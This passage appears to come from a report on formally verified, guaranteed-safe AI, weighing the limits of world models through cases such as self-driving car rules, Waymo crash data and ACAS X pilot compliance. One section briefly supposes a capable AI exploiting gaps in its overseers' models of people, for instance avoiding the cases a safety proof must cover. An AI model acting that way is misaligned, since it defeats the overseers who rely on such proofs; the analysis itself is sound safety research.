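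A careful person can eventually close such gaps in arithmetic, but the gap between a model and the world is harder to close. Logicians have a precise theory of how a program corresponds to a model but, as Smith points out, none of how a model corresponds to the world. Simulations don't help, because they run on the model too. *Reality Is the Final Verifier* (2026) similarly argues that to certify a model as complete, someone would have to show that it includes every condition that could affect the result. That is a claim about what the model leaves out, so nobody can settle it by reasoning inside the model. The paper allows an exception when people explicitly limit both what they want and the part of the world that counts. A DNA synthesiser that checks a signature comes close to fitting this exception, but a patient does not.

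Supporters of behaviour sets could answer that the radar model should have been wider. A model that let any signal come from any cause would have included the moon, but nobody could have used it to prove that the system would warn only of real attacks, because every signal might have been harmless. To prove anything useful, the designers would have had to rule out most causes, and they would have ruled out the moon without noticing.

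Smith also saw a dilemma over operators. If designers leave people out of a system, they can prove more about it, but nobody can step in when the model is wrong, as people did in 1960. If they include people, safety depends on what those people do, and at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant operators did the wrong thing. Designers can avoid the dilemma by proving only how the machine responds to each operator action. But they may then be able to prove only that the machine "raises this line by three volts", rather than that it "launches a missile only if the attack is real".

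Smith thought some living things were harder to model than others. Bacterial infections of the blood were among the more regular subjects, along with warehouse stocks and flight paths. Negotiation, teaching and anything else involving deliberate human action were much harder.

### Does the argument prove too much?

The philosopher James Fetzer went further in *Program Verification* (1988). He argued that mathematicians can prove things about an algorithm because it is a logical structure. But a program running on a computer is a physical cause, and knowledge of causes is always uncertain because it comes from observation. He concluded that a completely reliable method of guaranteeing a program's performance was "not even a theoretical possibility".

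Fetzer's argument drew furious letters from computer scientists. One, printed under the heading *Editorial Process Verification*, complained that nobody in the field was aiming for an absolute guarantee. But Tony Hoare, a founder of the field, had expressed the view Fetzer attacked. Jon Barwise's *Mathematical Proofs of Computer System Correctness* (1989) quotes him as writing that pure deduction from a program's text could in principle reveal all the consequences of running it.

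The logician Barwise thought that Fetzer had described a gap in all applied mathematics. People usually can't prove that a model fits the system it describes, but they can still have good reasons to believe it does, either because the model has predicted well or because they built the system and understand it. By this standard, models of computers were better than most.

Fetzer's argument applies to a microkernel as much as to a crowd, but the attackers in the HACMS trials knew the whole design and could not break in. A guarantee can evidently be worth having without being certain. How much a model differs from the real system matters more than whether it differs at all, and Barwise's reasons for trusting models of computers are much weaker for models of people, because nobody designed people.

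Fetzer's position was also more moderate than the title suggests. In online discussions after the article, Fetzer accepted that verification could exist as a branch of applied mathematics, and Fetzer (1990) wrote that formal checks alone might be enough for a Nintendo game but not for radiation therapy. In *The philosophical problem of induction, and the problem of Fetzer*, the computer scientist Lawrence Paulson (2025) considers the argument valid only against someone who would abandon testing. The developers of seL4 still test the code they assume to be correct in the proof, the kernel's timing, and whether its interface does what they intended.

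### What the proof covered on Mars

Andrew Dickson applied this kind of scepticism to guaranteed-safe AI in August 2024. One of Dickson's examples is the Perseverance lander, which reached Mars in 2021. Engineers at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory used a verification tool to make sure that bugs in the onboard software would not cause a failure. The tool did not cover short circuits, defective transistors or the physical process of landing.

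About half of all Mars missions have failed, and Dickson cites an analysis that attributes roughly 20 per cent of the risk to software. If those figures applied to a new mission, perfect software would cut the chance of failure from 50 per cent to 40, which is well worth having but far from a guaranteed landing. The engineers may have been able to prove more than they chose to. On the other hand, Mars is a fairly easy case, because a lander doesn't have to deal with people, such as pedestrians or patients.

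The safety engineer Nancy Leveson writes, in a column quoted by the blogger egdaylight, that virtually all accidents involving software come from unsafe requirements. If she is right, a program can meet its specification exactly and still hurt someone.

Dickson set out five limitations on what formal verification could do for AI safety in the near term. Ammann later replied to Dickson and other critics.

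| Dickson's limitation | Ammann's reply | What remains open for people and bodies |
|---|---|---|
| Proofs will cover only rough approximations of the physical world, over short periods | A cautious model can support a sound limit, and short periods are often enough | Whether the model is cautious enough |
| There will be no strong proofs for threats that are hard to model, which include most of the serious ones | The method suits well-understood fields, and securing those would reduce other dangers | Threats that depend on what particular people do |
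| Nobody will have complete data on starting conditions | Only exact predictions need complete data | How to find the right limits |
| AI will not help enough until it is too late | AI can soon help people to write models and proofs | How to show that a model is true |
| Checking that a proof describes a particular machine will take constant inspection | Cryptography can tie a proof to a device, if the hardware is trustworthy | Whether a proof about one patient applies to another |

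On starting conditions, Dickson points to a map of a piece of human brain that Google scientists completed in 2024. It covered about a millionth of the brain and took up 1.4 petabytes, so mapping a whole brain in the same detail would take about a million times as much data. Ammann is right that a safety limit doesn't require anything near this much detail. For example, a model of a drug can allow for every body weight between 50 and 100 kilograms, and the proof will then cover any patient in that range, even if their exact weight is unknown.

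But if absorption of the drug also depends on a stomach illness that the modeller has left out, the range of predicted doses may be too narrow, however carefully the modeller has allowed for weight. A range of values accounts for uncertainty about things that somebody has thought of. It would have covered the moon over Greenland only if it happened to be wide enough already.

Inspection is also more limited when people are involved. An inspector can check a synthesiser's serial number and seals against the certificate, but has nothing equivalent to check on a patient. A patient who matched the model in January may not match it after an illness in March.

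### Has the problem only moved?

In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds argues that a world model doesn't solve the problem but has "just moved it around a bit", because somebody still has to show that the model matches reality closely enough. Hatfield-Dodds would rather spend the time on threat modelling, in which people list the dangers they are worried about and work out why each would or would not be a problem. Hatfield-Dodds still sees a place for formal verification among other safety methods.

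Dalrymple and colleagues reply that a world model's assumptions are at least written down, which is a valid but limited point. A team doing threat modelling for the chemical plant might write "operator misses the alarm" and mark it as unlikely. The formal model requires a number for the operator's response rate and shows how much depends on it. The uncertainty about the operator remains, but it now concerns a rate that someone can measure.

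A written model contains only the assumptions that the modellers noticed or that the mathematics forced them to make. Outsiders can dispute the stated assumptions, but they have to think of the missing ones themselves. Smith agreed that trying to prove a program correct often exposes mistakes, because people have to spell out the model, but objected to the word "correctness", which Smith considered "somewhere between misleading and immoral". The word "guaranteed" has the same fault if a reader thinks a certificate about equations is about a patient.

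Hatfield-Dodds also complains about the proposals' scope, saying that supporters use closed, well-understood fields to argue that guarantees are feasible, but argue that they are important because current or near-future AI needs them. Hatfield-Dodds concedes that these arguments often come from different people. Ammann answers that many narrow applications could add up, and that secure infrastructure would limit the damage a hostile person or AI could do. This is plausible for the software in a power station, but securing infrastructure does little about an AI that does harm through conversations.

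### Can anyone write down what harm is?

A perfect world model would still need a specification. Robin Young (2025), in *What is Harm?*, argues that nobody can specify harm completely for any system if the meaning of harm comes from outside the specification. *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety* (2025) states the result as a theorem:

I(O; I) < H(O)

O is the truth about whether something is harmful, and I is the specification. H(O), the entropy of O, measures how uncertain the answer is before anyone consults the specification. A yes-or-no question with even odds has an entropy of one bit. I(O; I), the mutual information, is how much of that uncertainty the specification removes. According to Young's theorem, some uncertainty always remains, however much data the designers have.

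Uncertainty alone does not prove the strict inequality, because the two sides would be equal if a rule happened to give the right answer in every case. The inequality depends on Young's premise that harm always contains something the specification lacks, which comes close to assuming the conclusion. The premise is still believable in medicine, where, as Young remarks, people have tried for millennia to specify harm fully and failed.

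A specification that doesn't capture the whole meaning of harm can also be safe, if its designers can accept blocking some harmless actions. Suppose that ten of 100 possible actions are harmful. A cautious specification rejects 30 actions, including all ten harmful ones. A more accurate one rejects nine actions, all of them harmful, and allows the tenth. Young proposes the ratio I(O; I) / H(O) as a measure of how well a system is aligned. The accurate specification scores about 83 per cent and the cautious one about 41 per cent, even though only the cautious one prevents all the harm.

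Somebody still has to know that the 30 rejected actions include all ten harmful ones. When people disagree about what counts as harm, the designers can reject anything that anyone objects to, but this blocks many more actions. Engineers have usually avoided this problem by using an incomplete definition of harm, which has evidently been good enough for a lot of useful work. According to *Risk of What?* (Fearnley, Cairns and Stoneham, 2025), system safety focused for decades on physical harm to people, property and the environment, and is now under pressure to include wider social harms from AI.

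In an appendix, Dalrymple and colleagues formally define an event as causing harm if it leads to an outcome worse than a default level and some alternative would have led to a better one. *A Causal Analysis of Harm* (2022), which calls philosophers' attempts to explain harm "a mess", provides a test case in which a self-driving car steers into a safety fence and injures a man. Under the definition, the car harmed him if the default is that he arrives unhurt and braking would have left him with only a bruise, but not if every alternative would have killed him. The definition gives clear answers only after someone has chosen the default level and listed the alternatives, so much of the ambiguity that concerns Young moves into the model's inputs.

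Young instead proposes hard physical limits on a machine's speed, force and reach, which would work like a circuit breaker whatever the software did. Such limits suit a robot arm but are less help with an insulin pump, because a dose that is right for a large meal could be dangerous without the meal.

### If an AI can predict people, can its overseers?

Dalrymple and colleagues reply, more ambitiously, that if people are predictable enough for an AI to carry out dangerous plans, overseers should be able to model them too. But a proof has to cover every route, not just the one working route that a plan needs. An example with invented numbers illustrates how much difference this makes.

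Suppose a criminal uses an AI to steal a password by sending a fraudulent message to 20 employees, each of whom independently has a 10 per cent chance of falling for it. The chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88 per cent. The AI doesn't have to predict which one. An overseer who wants the total risk to be below 1 in 10,000 must show that each employee's chance is no more than about 5 in a million. The AI's estimate that one person in ten falls for such messages would be accurate, but the overseer could conclude from it only that no such proof exists and that the password needs other protection.

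Access to the AI's own model might not solve this. Suppose the title of *General agents contain world models* (2025) is true and overseers could copy the model out of the AI. They would have a trained black-box simulator, which is Level 1 on Dalrymple and colleagues' scale. To audit it, they would have to make it readable to people, and Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that this is possible without losing accuracy. Their reply therefore supports the claim that an accurate model could exist, but not that anyone could inspect it.

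Accuracy is also a poor substitute for inspection. Yu (2026) concludes in *Towards Safe World Models*, a survey of 163 works, that predictive accuracy alone cannot show that a world model is safe, because errors in observation, memory or evaluation can spread into unsafe decisions. A model might predict people's behaviour correctly 999 times in 1,000 and be wrong every time somebody panics. A safety proof would have to cover the people who panic, whereas an AI looking for an opportunity could avoid them.

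A capable AI could still help its overseers by looking for gaps in their model. Ammann suggests tools that search for surprising consequences of a specification and for cases that break it. Such a tool might have shown the radar's designers that their model left out the moon, but finding no other gaps would not have proved that there were none.

### What AI has made cheaper

In 2024 Dickson already accepted that AI would probably help prove theorems, but doubted that it would greatly help with the modelling and specification that come before proof. Experts in fields such as physics and biology had spent millions of hours on that work, and Dickson did not expect a great many more workers of human ability to produce a breakthrough. Dickson concluded that major help would come only with superintelligence, if at all, and that this would be too late.

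Major help with proofs has come sooner than that. In early 2025, Ammann cited a benchmark of mathematics problems on which AI provers' success rate had risen from 26 to 63 per cent in a year. By autumn 2026, AI systems were finding machine-checked proofs of major open problems. The eleven person-years that seL4's proof took are no longer a good guide to how much work such a proof would need.

Mathematicians had also spent an enormous amount of time on those open problems, so past effort by human experts is a weak reason to expect little from AI. A better reason for doubt is that models of patients are harder to check than proofs. In mathematics, an AI can try thousands of arguments and use a proof checker to find out quickly which ones work. Nobody has a program that can check whether a model of a patient is true, so researchers have to give the patient a dose and wait for the result.

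AI can reduce the work of writing a model more easily than the work of showing that it is right. Ammann expects assistants to draft formal models for experts to check, and to search the scientific literature for hypotheses. Drafting a model of how stress affects insulin sensitivity might soon take an afternoon, but testing it could still require following patients for a year, and showing that a failure is rare would still take many trials.

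Recent surveys give little reason to expect that models learned directly from data will avoid this problem. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) finds that current models learn well from internet images and video but remain brittle when they must interact with the real world in safety-critical situations. Chen and Zhu (2026), in *From Generative Engines to Actionable Simulators*, warn that realistic video is not evidence that a model has learned cause and effect. They use medical decisions as their hardest test, because doctors cannot learn by trial and error when mistakes are irreversible. A model must predict what would have happened under a treatment the patient did not receive, and a recording of what did happen is not enough by itself to show this.

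Cheaper proofs also provide a test of one of Dickson's arguments. Dickson reasoned that proofs of safe behaviour in the physical world would be so valuable that, if they were practical, engineers would already have produced some for drones or cars. But cost could also explain why there were none in 2024. If cost was the main obstacle, guarantees for physical systems should now start to appear, whereas if the obstacle was modelling, the new proofs should be mostly about software. ARIA's move to cybersecurity fits the second prediction, but ARIA gave urgency as its main reason, and it is too early to treat the move as strong evidence.

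## Do drivers and pedestrians stay within the behaviour a proof assumes?

Several theorems show that an automated car will not cause a collision as long as the people around it stay within stated limits. Researchers had already proved them when Dickson, in 2024, took a supposed absence of safety proofs for cars as a sign that such proofs were impractical. Roads are a favourable place to try behaviour sets because other drivers can usually keep the car safe just by refraining from certain actions, many of which traffic law already prohibits.

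### A formula for following distance

No car can protect itself from everybody. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017), a paper from the driving-technology company Mobileye, describes a car on a busy motorway with others in front, behind and on both sides. Any of them could hit it whatever it did, and it could avoid such situations only by staying parked. The paper therefore requires only that the car never cause an accident and that it be able to compensate for reasonable mistakes by others.

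Their model, Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), is a mathematical version of the legal duty to take reasonable care. It has rules about following, cutting in, right of way, poor visibility and avoiding accidents that others have started. The rule about following gives a minimum distance d between a car and the one in front:

d = v₁ρ + ½aρ² + (v₁ + aρ)² / 2b − v₂² / 2B

- v₁ is the speed of the rear car and v₂ the speed of the front car.
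- ρ is the rear car's response time.
- a is the most the rear car may accelerate during that time.
- b is the least it will brake afterwards.
- B is the hardest the front car will brake.

The first two terms give the distance the rear car covers before it responds, the third gives its braking distance, and the last gives the front car's braking distance. If the result is negative, the minimum distance is zero.

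Suppose both cars are travelling at 20 metres per second (72 km/h). The rear car responds in 0.5 seconds, may accelerate at up to 3 m/s² in that time, and then brakes at 4 m/s² or more. The front car brakes at no more than 8 m/s². The four terms are then 10, 0.4, 57.8 and 25 metres. Subtracting the last from the sum of the first three gives a minimum gap of about 43 metres.

The proof that this is enough has two parts. First, since the front car may brake harder than the rear one, the gap is smallest either at the start or when both cars have stopped, and the formula keeps it above zero at both moments. The second part extends this to a whole journey. Whenever the gap falls below d, the rear car has ρ seconds to respond and must then brake until the gap is safe again or the car has stopped, so it gets from one safe moment to the next without hitting the car in front. *Slow Down, Move Over*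 (2023) confirmed the result for cars in a single lane using KeYmaera X, a theorem prover for systems that combine software with physical motion.

### The price of a wider assumption

B is the only term in the formula that describes another person's future behaviour. A larger B covers more of what the driver in front might do, but it also makes the rear car leave a larger gap. The table keeps the other figures from the example and also shows how many cars one lane could carry if every car were five metres long and kept exactly the minimum distance.

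| Hardest braking assumed for the front car | Minimum distance | Cars per lane per hour |
|---|---|---|
| 6 m/s² | 35 m | 1,800 |
| 8 m/s² | 43 m | 1,500 |
| 10 m/s² | 48 m | 1,350 |
| No limit | 68 m | 980 |

Without a limit on how hard other vehicles can brake, the car has to treat every vehicle ahead as already stopped. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues reject this because traffic could not flow normally. They want regulators to set the values used in the proof, because these determine what every driver, human or robotic, may assume about the others.

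If the regulator chooses 6 m/s² and the driver in front brakes at 8 m/s², the theorem no longer applies. In the worst case, the rear car would hit the stationary front car at about 8 metres per second (29 km/h). But if the rear car did not accelerate while responding and then also braked at 8 m/s², it would stop with about 25 metres to spare. Cautious assumptions about the rear car can make up for an optimistic one about the front car, but this is not guaranteed.

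The assumptions about pedestrians are narrower. For someone standing in a residential street, Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues suggest a response time of half a second and a limit of 2 m/s² on acceleration and braking. The car then has to stay out of a circle around the pedestrian with a radius of only 50 centimetres, provided the pedestrian notices the car and stops. Someone looking at a phone who keeps walking would leave the circle within a second. At a crossing where the pedestrian has a red light, the car can drive past at normal speed on the assumption that the person will stay on the pavement. If the person steps out too late for the car to stop, the car is not responsible under RSS.

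Some crashes have no clearly responsible party. Suppose a car follows another at the required 43 metres, and the front car swerves at the last moment around a stationary vehicle. The following car may need 68 metres to stop and has only about 43. It was entitled to assume that the front car would keep a safe distance from whatever was ahead. The driver who swerved broke the rule about keeping a safe distance but isn't involved in the collision.

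### Checking against every lawful movement

In *Fail-safe Motion Planning for Online Verification of Autonomous Vehicles Using Convex Optimization*, Pek and Althoff object that RSS cannot give strong guarantees because other people may not follow its common-sense rules. Their own method also assumes that other people follow rules, but it bases this assumption on traffic law, and the car checks its plans against it several times a second.

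In *Using online verification to prevent autonomous vehicles from causing accidents* (2020), Pek, Manzinger and colleagues aim for "legal safety", which means that the car never causes an accident, whatever other road users do within the traffic rules.

Pek's thesis, *Provably Safe Motion Planning for Autonomous Vehicles Through Online Verification* (2020), explains how to calculate what other road users might do. The software starts with every movement that is physically possible for a vehicle, given a limit on its acceleration. It then removes the unlawful ones, such as reversing in a lane, crossing into oncoming traffic or following the automated car too closely. Pek drew most of the traffic rules from the Vienna Convention on Road Traffic, which 78 countries had adopted. The remaining movements determine the places each vehicle could lawfully occupy at each moment.

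If the programmers forget a traffic rule, the set of behaviours the proof covers becomes larger, so the car is more cautious than necessary but the proof still holds. This is an advantage over the radar model, which was too narrow because it left out the moon. The advantage doesn't extend to obstacles the sensors miss, because the method assumes that the car detects obstacles as soon as they come into view.

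The car's ordinary planner proposes a route based on what other people will most likely do. The software finds the last moment at which the car could still avoid a collision whatever lawful moves the others make, and plans a fallback from that moment, such as braking to a standstill or swerving into a free lane. The car may follow the new plan only if such a fallback exists. Otherwise it keeps to the last plan that passed, including its fallback. As in the simplex architecture, the planner needs no proof. *SanDRA* (2025) applies similar checks and fallbacks to a language model that makes driving decisions.

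The choice of fallback also affects how large an area the prediction has to cover. A car at 20 metres per second stops in 2.5 seconds if it brakes at 8 m/s², but takes five seconds at a more comfortable 4 m/s². In twice the time, a pedestrian who may walk in any direction can reach four times the area. *Tackling Occlusions & Limited Sensor Range with Set-based Safety Verification* (2018) finds that overly comfortable fallbacks make the car more likely to drive too cautiously, and chooses 4 m/s² as a compromise.

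When somebody breaks a rule, the software drops the assumption that this person will obey it and predicts a wider range of possible movements for them alone. This helps with a driver who has been speeding for some time, but much less with a sudden violation. Suppose two cars are approaching each other at 14 metres per second (50 km/h) each, and one crosses the centre line when they are 30 metres apart. If the automated car responds in 0.3 seconds and brakes at 8 m/s², it will still be moving at about 7 metres per second when they collide, and the other car may not have slowed at all.

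### Tests on a track and in Munich

Pek and Althoff report 127 experiments with a BMW test car, which remained safe in all of them. In one, they gave the car a deliberately bad planner that chose random speeds and made it swerve from side to side, and placed a foam dummy of a car in its lane. The fallback stopped the car just in front of the dummy. In another, a simulated vehicle cut in about 45 metres ahead and braked hard, and the test car swerved onto the hard shoulder.

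These tests show that the fallbacks work on a real car, but they provide little evidence about how people behave, because the researchers decided what the dummies and simulated road users would do. One simulated pedestrian walked into the road at 1.5 metres per second, and the model's limit for pedestrians was 2. A running child would exceed that limit. For the 2020 article, the team used scenes recorded in real traffic. The tests were simulations based on drives through Munich, according to the engineering magazine Tech Briefs. The car again carried out only safe plans, even with a planner that did not account for other road users.

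Pek and Althoff also measured how often the method would interrupt an ordinary journey. A person drove the BMW along a 17-kilometre route into Munich or back four times on a March afternoon in 2019, and the software later checked the recordings. On the drive with the most interventions, it made 6,157 checks in about 23 minutes. In 98.4 per cent of them, it found a fallback that was safe against every lawful movement of other road users. The method can therefore allow for all of these movements and still be practical, at least on a route where the driver usually had right of way.

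Of the 101 failed checks, 47 came from unsafe situations. In 26 of these, the test car's driver was too close to the vehicle in front. Another 18 came from high uncertainty about the surroundings, and three from one pedestrian who suddenly stepped into the lane. The other 54 were false alarms. In 33 of them, the software predicted that oncoming cars would turn across the test car's path, because it had no right-of-way rules. Numerical errors caused 14, and a vehicle that drove off the edge of the map caused seven. The longest false alarm would have lasted 1.75 seconds and slowed the car by about 30 per cent.

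Adding right-of-way rules would remove most of the false alarms, but the proof would then depend on every oncoming driver giving way.

The driver was too close on 26 checks, about 0.4 per cent of the total, or roughly 15 seconds in every hour of driving. The software assumes that people driving behind an automated car never follow too closely. One driver on one afternoon is a tiny sample, and this was the worst of the four drives, but the driver was doing nothing unusual.

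### How engineers choose the limits

Traffic law is an imperfect guide to how people normally behave on the road. Driving slightly over the speed limit is common even though it is illegal, and emergency stops are legal but rare. IEEE's *Literature Review on Kinematic Properties of Road Users* (2022) concludes that automated cars cannot rely only on people following traffic rules and must also make assumptions about "reasonably foreseeable behavior".

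IEEE, a professional body for engineers, published a standard on those assumptions, IEEE 2846-2022, in April 2022. It gives a minimum list of assumptions that developers must consider for each of a set of driving scenarios. IEEE's working group notes that the standard leaves out errors in perception and prediction and does not guarantee the safety of the whole system. A companion guide (IEEE, 2024) describes how to find suitable values for the assumptions and validate them.

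Certad, Tschernuth and Olaverri-Monreal (2023) applied the standard's method to driving scenarios. They identified which movements of other road users matter for safety, then expressed the assumptions as numerical bounds on those movements.

A bound taken from data will still fail sometimes. As with a margin from conformal prediction, setting B to the hardest of 9,999 recorded stops leaves on average a 1 in 10,000 chance that the next stop is harder. That risk is small for a single driver, but a fleet that meets one braking car per mile would encounter about 27,000 harder stops in 271 million miles. The theorem would not cover these stops, although most would do no harm, for the reasons given earlier.

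### What driverless taxis have shown

Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, already has a fleet of that size. Its cars had covered 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. Waymo calculates that human drivers covering the same distance in the same areas would have had about 1,020 crashes that injured someone. Its own cars had about 180, which is 82 per cent fewer, and the reduction for serious injuries and deaths was 95 per cent. The comparison follows the method Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues used in *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks*. They took the human rates from police reports and matched them for location and for types of road and vehicle.

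The reduction varies greatly with the type of crash:

| Type of injury crash | Expected with human drivers | Waymo | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 | −97% |
| Between vehicles at an intersection | 404 | 15 | −96% |
| With a pedestrian | 93 | 7 | −93% |
| With a cyclist | 65 | 9 | −86% |
| Secondary (after an earlier collision) | 55 | 23 | −59% |
| Front of one vehicle into the rear of another | 169 | 88 | −48% |

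Front-to-rear crashes make up about a sixth of human drivers' crashes but about half of Waymo's, probably because people drive into the back of the taxis, which a taxi can do little to prevent. The airbag figures fit this explanation. When a crash involving a Waymo car sets off an airbag in any vehicle, an airbag opens in the Waymo car only about one time in six, compared with about two times in three for a human driver's car. Front airbags open mainly in vehicles that hit something head-on, which suggests that the taxis are more often the ones being hit.

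Waymo's crash counts don't establish how many crashes other drivers began. Its count of front-to-rear crashes doesn't show which vehicle was in front, and the company doesn't publish who was at fault because it considers fault a legal question. If other drivers began every front-to-rear and secondary crash, they would have started about 60 per cent of the taxis' injury crashes. The true share could be lower, or higher if they also began many crashes of other types.

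Waymo has also simulated how its software would have handled real fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona. The software avoided all of the crashes when it replaced the driver who started the conflict, and 82 per cent when it replaced the driver who had to respond. An automated car can therefore prevent much, but not all, of the harm that begins with someone else's mistake.

### Blame and injury

A proof of legal safety does not cover crashes caused by other people breaking the law. Suppose a driver runs a red light, hits a driverless taxi and injures its passenger. This doesn't violate legal safety, but it counts as harm under the example specification in ARIA's programme, because the passenger would have been unharmed if the taxi had stayed parked. Pek's software would try to reduce the damage, and RSS requires the car to avoid the crash if it can do so without causing another, but neither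 is guaranteed to succeed.

The fallback can add to the harm that the proof leaves out. It often means braking, and a car that brakes for no obvious reason is more likely to be hit from behind. The driver behind would usually be to blame, so the theorem would remain true even if such crashes became more common. Pek and Althoff could not observe this effect in Munich because they ran the software on recordings, where nobody had to react to its braking.

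Pek and colleagues state this limit in their definition, and a court might reasonably require no more of a human driver. But a regulator who wants to reduce injuries needs the crash figures as well as the proof.

### What crash figures cannot test

Waymo's record is good evidence that its cars are safer than human drivers on the streets where they operate, but it is not a test of RSS or online verification. Waymo uses a safety case, a structured argument supported by test results, to decide whether to release new software. Its crash rate would be equally strong evidence of safety without any theorem about other drivers.

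A crash rate is also weak evidence of whether a proof's assumptions are true. Waymo reports that at its present scale, its cars regularly meet drivers who run red lights and pedestrians who suddenly appear from behind parked vehicles. Yet they have had only 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections. So people can break an assumption often and cause little harm if the car reacts well. A car could also satisfy a proof of legal safety and still have many crashes that other people cause.

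The comparison also excludes motorways, and its cities get little snow. Quartz (2026) reports that the taxis keep to urban roads the company has already mapped. Waymo combines the results of many software versions and considers its mileage too small to compare deaths separately. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues estimated that showing a rate of one death per billion hours of driving would take 30 billion miles, and that a change to the planning software would mean starting again. Waymo has covered less than one per cent of that distance.

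The fleet's operator could test the assumptions much sooner by counting how often people violate them instead of counting crashes. The cars' sensors track nearby vehicles and pedestrians, so the recordings should show how hard drivers brake, how closely they follow and how often they fail to give way. Engineers could compare those movements with the limits in a proof and publish the counts. If the earlier estimate is roughly right, they would have thousands of violations to study, most of which hurt nobody.

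## Do operators do what the proof requires of them?

An operator, unlike another driver on the road, must act to keep the system safe, often within seconds. Aviation is a good place to compare proofs that rely on this with practice, because researchers have proved theorems about a collision warning that works only if the pilot acts on it, and radar records show how pilots respond.

### Five seconds and a quarter of g

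Large aircraft carry a system called TCAS, which warns pilots when another aircraft is about to come too close. It issues an advisory such as "climb" or "level off", and the pilot normally carries it out by hand. The US Federal Aviation Administration has developed a successor, ACAS X, to prevent near mid-air collisions, in which two aircraft come within 500 feet of each other horizontally and 100 feet vertically.

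Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues (2016), in *A Formally Verified Hybrid System for Safe Advisories*, worked out when the advice of ACAS X is safe. They assumed that the pilot starts to respond within five seconds and accelerates the aircraft vertically at g/4 or more, where g is the acceleration due to gravity. If the system strengthens its advice, they assumed a response within three seconds and an acceleration of at least g/3.

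Suppose an aircraft is flying level when the pilot is told to climb at 1,500 feet per minute, or 25 feet per second. If the pilot flies level until responding, the height gained by time t is:

h = v(t − δ) − v²/2a

Here v is the required climbing speed, δ is the pilot's delay and a is the acceleration. The formula applies once the aircraft has reached the required speed. With a delay of five seconds and an acceleration of 8 feet per second squared, or about g/4, the aircraft is about 336 feet higher after 20 seconds. Each further second of delay reduces the height gained by 25 feet, so a pilot who is four seconds late gains 100 feet less, which is the whole vertical margin in the definition of a near collision.

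The theorem covers more than this one path. After the delay, the pilot may climb faster than required, and the proof has to hold for every such response. During the delay, the pilot may do anything within a limit on acceleration, including descend. With a limit of g/2, which Jeannin and colleagues call usual, the aircraft in the example could be about 520 feet below its starting height after 20 seconds. They acknowledge that such a violent movement may be unrealistic. Allowing for such movements means that fewer advisories count as safe.

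If the other aircraft is in the safe region for an advisory, and the pilot responds as assumed, the two aircraft will not have a near collision. The theorem also assumes that both keep a constant horizontal course and speed and that the other aircraft does not change its vertical speed. Jeannin and colleagues say these restrictions weaken the guarantee. Cleaveland, Mitsch and Platzer (2022), in *Formally Verified Next-generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X*, later used hybrid games, models in which a proof can pit one player's choices against another's. *Refactoring-as-Propositions* (2026), which reuses the earlier models, still lists the pilot's reaction time among their assumptions.

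### Advice that would have caused a near collision

ACAS X chooses its advice from a table of scores, which its designers calculated by weighing the risk of collision against the disturbance to pilots. The table was too large to verify directly, so Jeannin and colleagues proved which advice would be safe in which positions and compared the results with the table. They checked 648 billion combinations of positions, speeds and previous advisories in about eight days on a 480-core cluster.

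The group's first version of the work, *A Formally Verified Hybrid System for the Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System* (Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues, 2015), required each advisory to be safe even if the pilot followed it forever. In about 15 billion of some 196 billion cases, the table gave advice that failed this test when better advice was available. The engineers regarded many of these counterexamples as false alarms, because ACAS X often starts with mild advice and strengthens it only if necessary.

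The later version also accepts advice that a second advisory could still correct. This left between 32 million and 899 million counterexamples, depending on the assumed delays and accelerations. But the pilot may now have to respond correctly twice.

In one counterexample to the first standard, an aircraft is climbing at 1,980 feet per minute, and another, 600 feet above it, is descending at 1,500 feet per minute. If neither pilot does anything, the first aircraft will pass about 560 feet above the second in 20 seconds. ACAS X tells the first pilot not to climb. A pilot who obeys at once levels off almost directly in the other's path, and they pass about 30 feet apart unless the system corrects itself in time. The ACAS X team had found the same fault in simulations and was already fixing it.

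This is a good use of a proof, and it does not depend on how often pilots obey. But the comparison covered only the points stored in the table, not the values ACAS X calculates between them, and it assumed that the system had the exact positions of both aircraft.

### What pilots did

*The assessment of pilot compliance with TCAS RAs*, by Michalski and Drozdowski (2022) of EUROCONTROL, the European organisation for air traffic safety, uses a year of radar recordings from the busiest part of European airspace. The data cover more than nine million flight hours and include 1,176 first advisories that lasted at least eight seconds.

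Judged strictly by the aircraft's vertical speed after eight seconds, pilots had followed only 38 per cent of the advisories that could be assessed. This is a little unfair to the pilots. An aircraft that is still climbing after an instruction to level off counts as going the wrong way, even if the pilot has begun to slow the climb. Michalski and Drozdowski therefore made a second assessment that allowed for a five-second reaction and an acceleration of 0.25 g, the same figures as in the ACAS X proof. It gave these results at eight seconds:

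| Advisory | Followed | Too weak | No response | Opposite | Excessive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Climb | 29% | 41% | 24% | 3% | 3% |
| Descend | 34% | 35% | 23% | 4% | 4% |
| Level off, usually from a descent | 69% | 23% | 3% | 0% | 5% |
| Level off, usually from a climb | 62% | 32% | 2% | 0% | 4% |
| All of these | 55% | 31% | 9% | 1% | 4% |

The basic theorem sets only a minimum response, so an excessive response still satisfies it. Even so, only about 59 per cent of these pilots did what the proof would require. The aircraft carried TCAS, not ACAS X, and the timing is approximate because the radar picture updated only every four seconds. Neither limitation seems likely to explain why so many pilots fell short.

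Designers could narrow the gap for some level-off advisories by assuming a longer delay, since pilots often respond to these late. A longer delay would hardly help with pilots who had not responded to an instruction to climb or descend. At eight seconds, there were 63 such pilots, and for 41 of them the advisory was still active four seconds later. Of those 41, one had by then begun a weak response, four were going the wrong way, and 36 had still done nothing. Responses were especially poor in aircraft that were flying level, where two of the 38 pilots who received an instruction to climb or descend followed it.

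The study did not examine why pilots did not follow advisories. They may sometimes ignore one because they can see the other aircraft. Michalski and Drozdowski found poor compliance even at high altitude, where pilots are less likely to see each other in time, although many people in aviation believe that pilots ignore advisories mostly at low altitude. Pilots also failed to follow over half of the second advisories that strengthened or reversed the first. There were few of these, but they matter because the later ACAS X theorem relies on a second advisory to correct the first.

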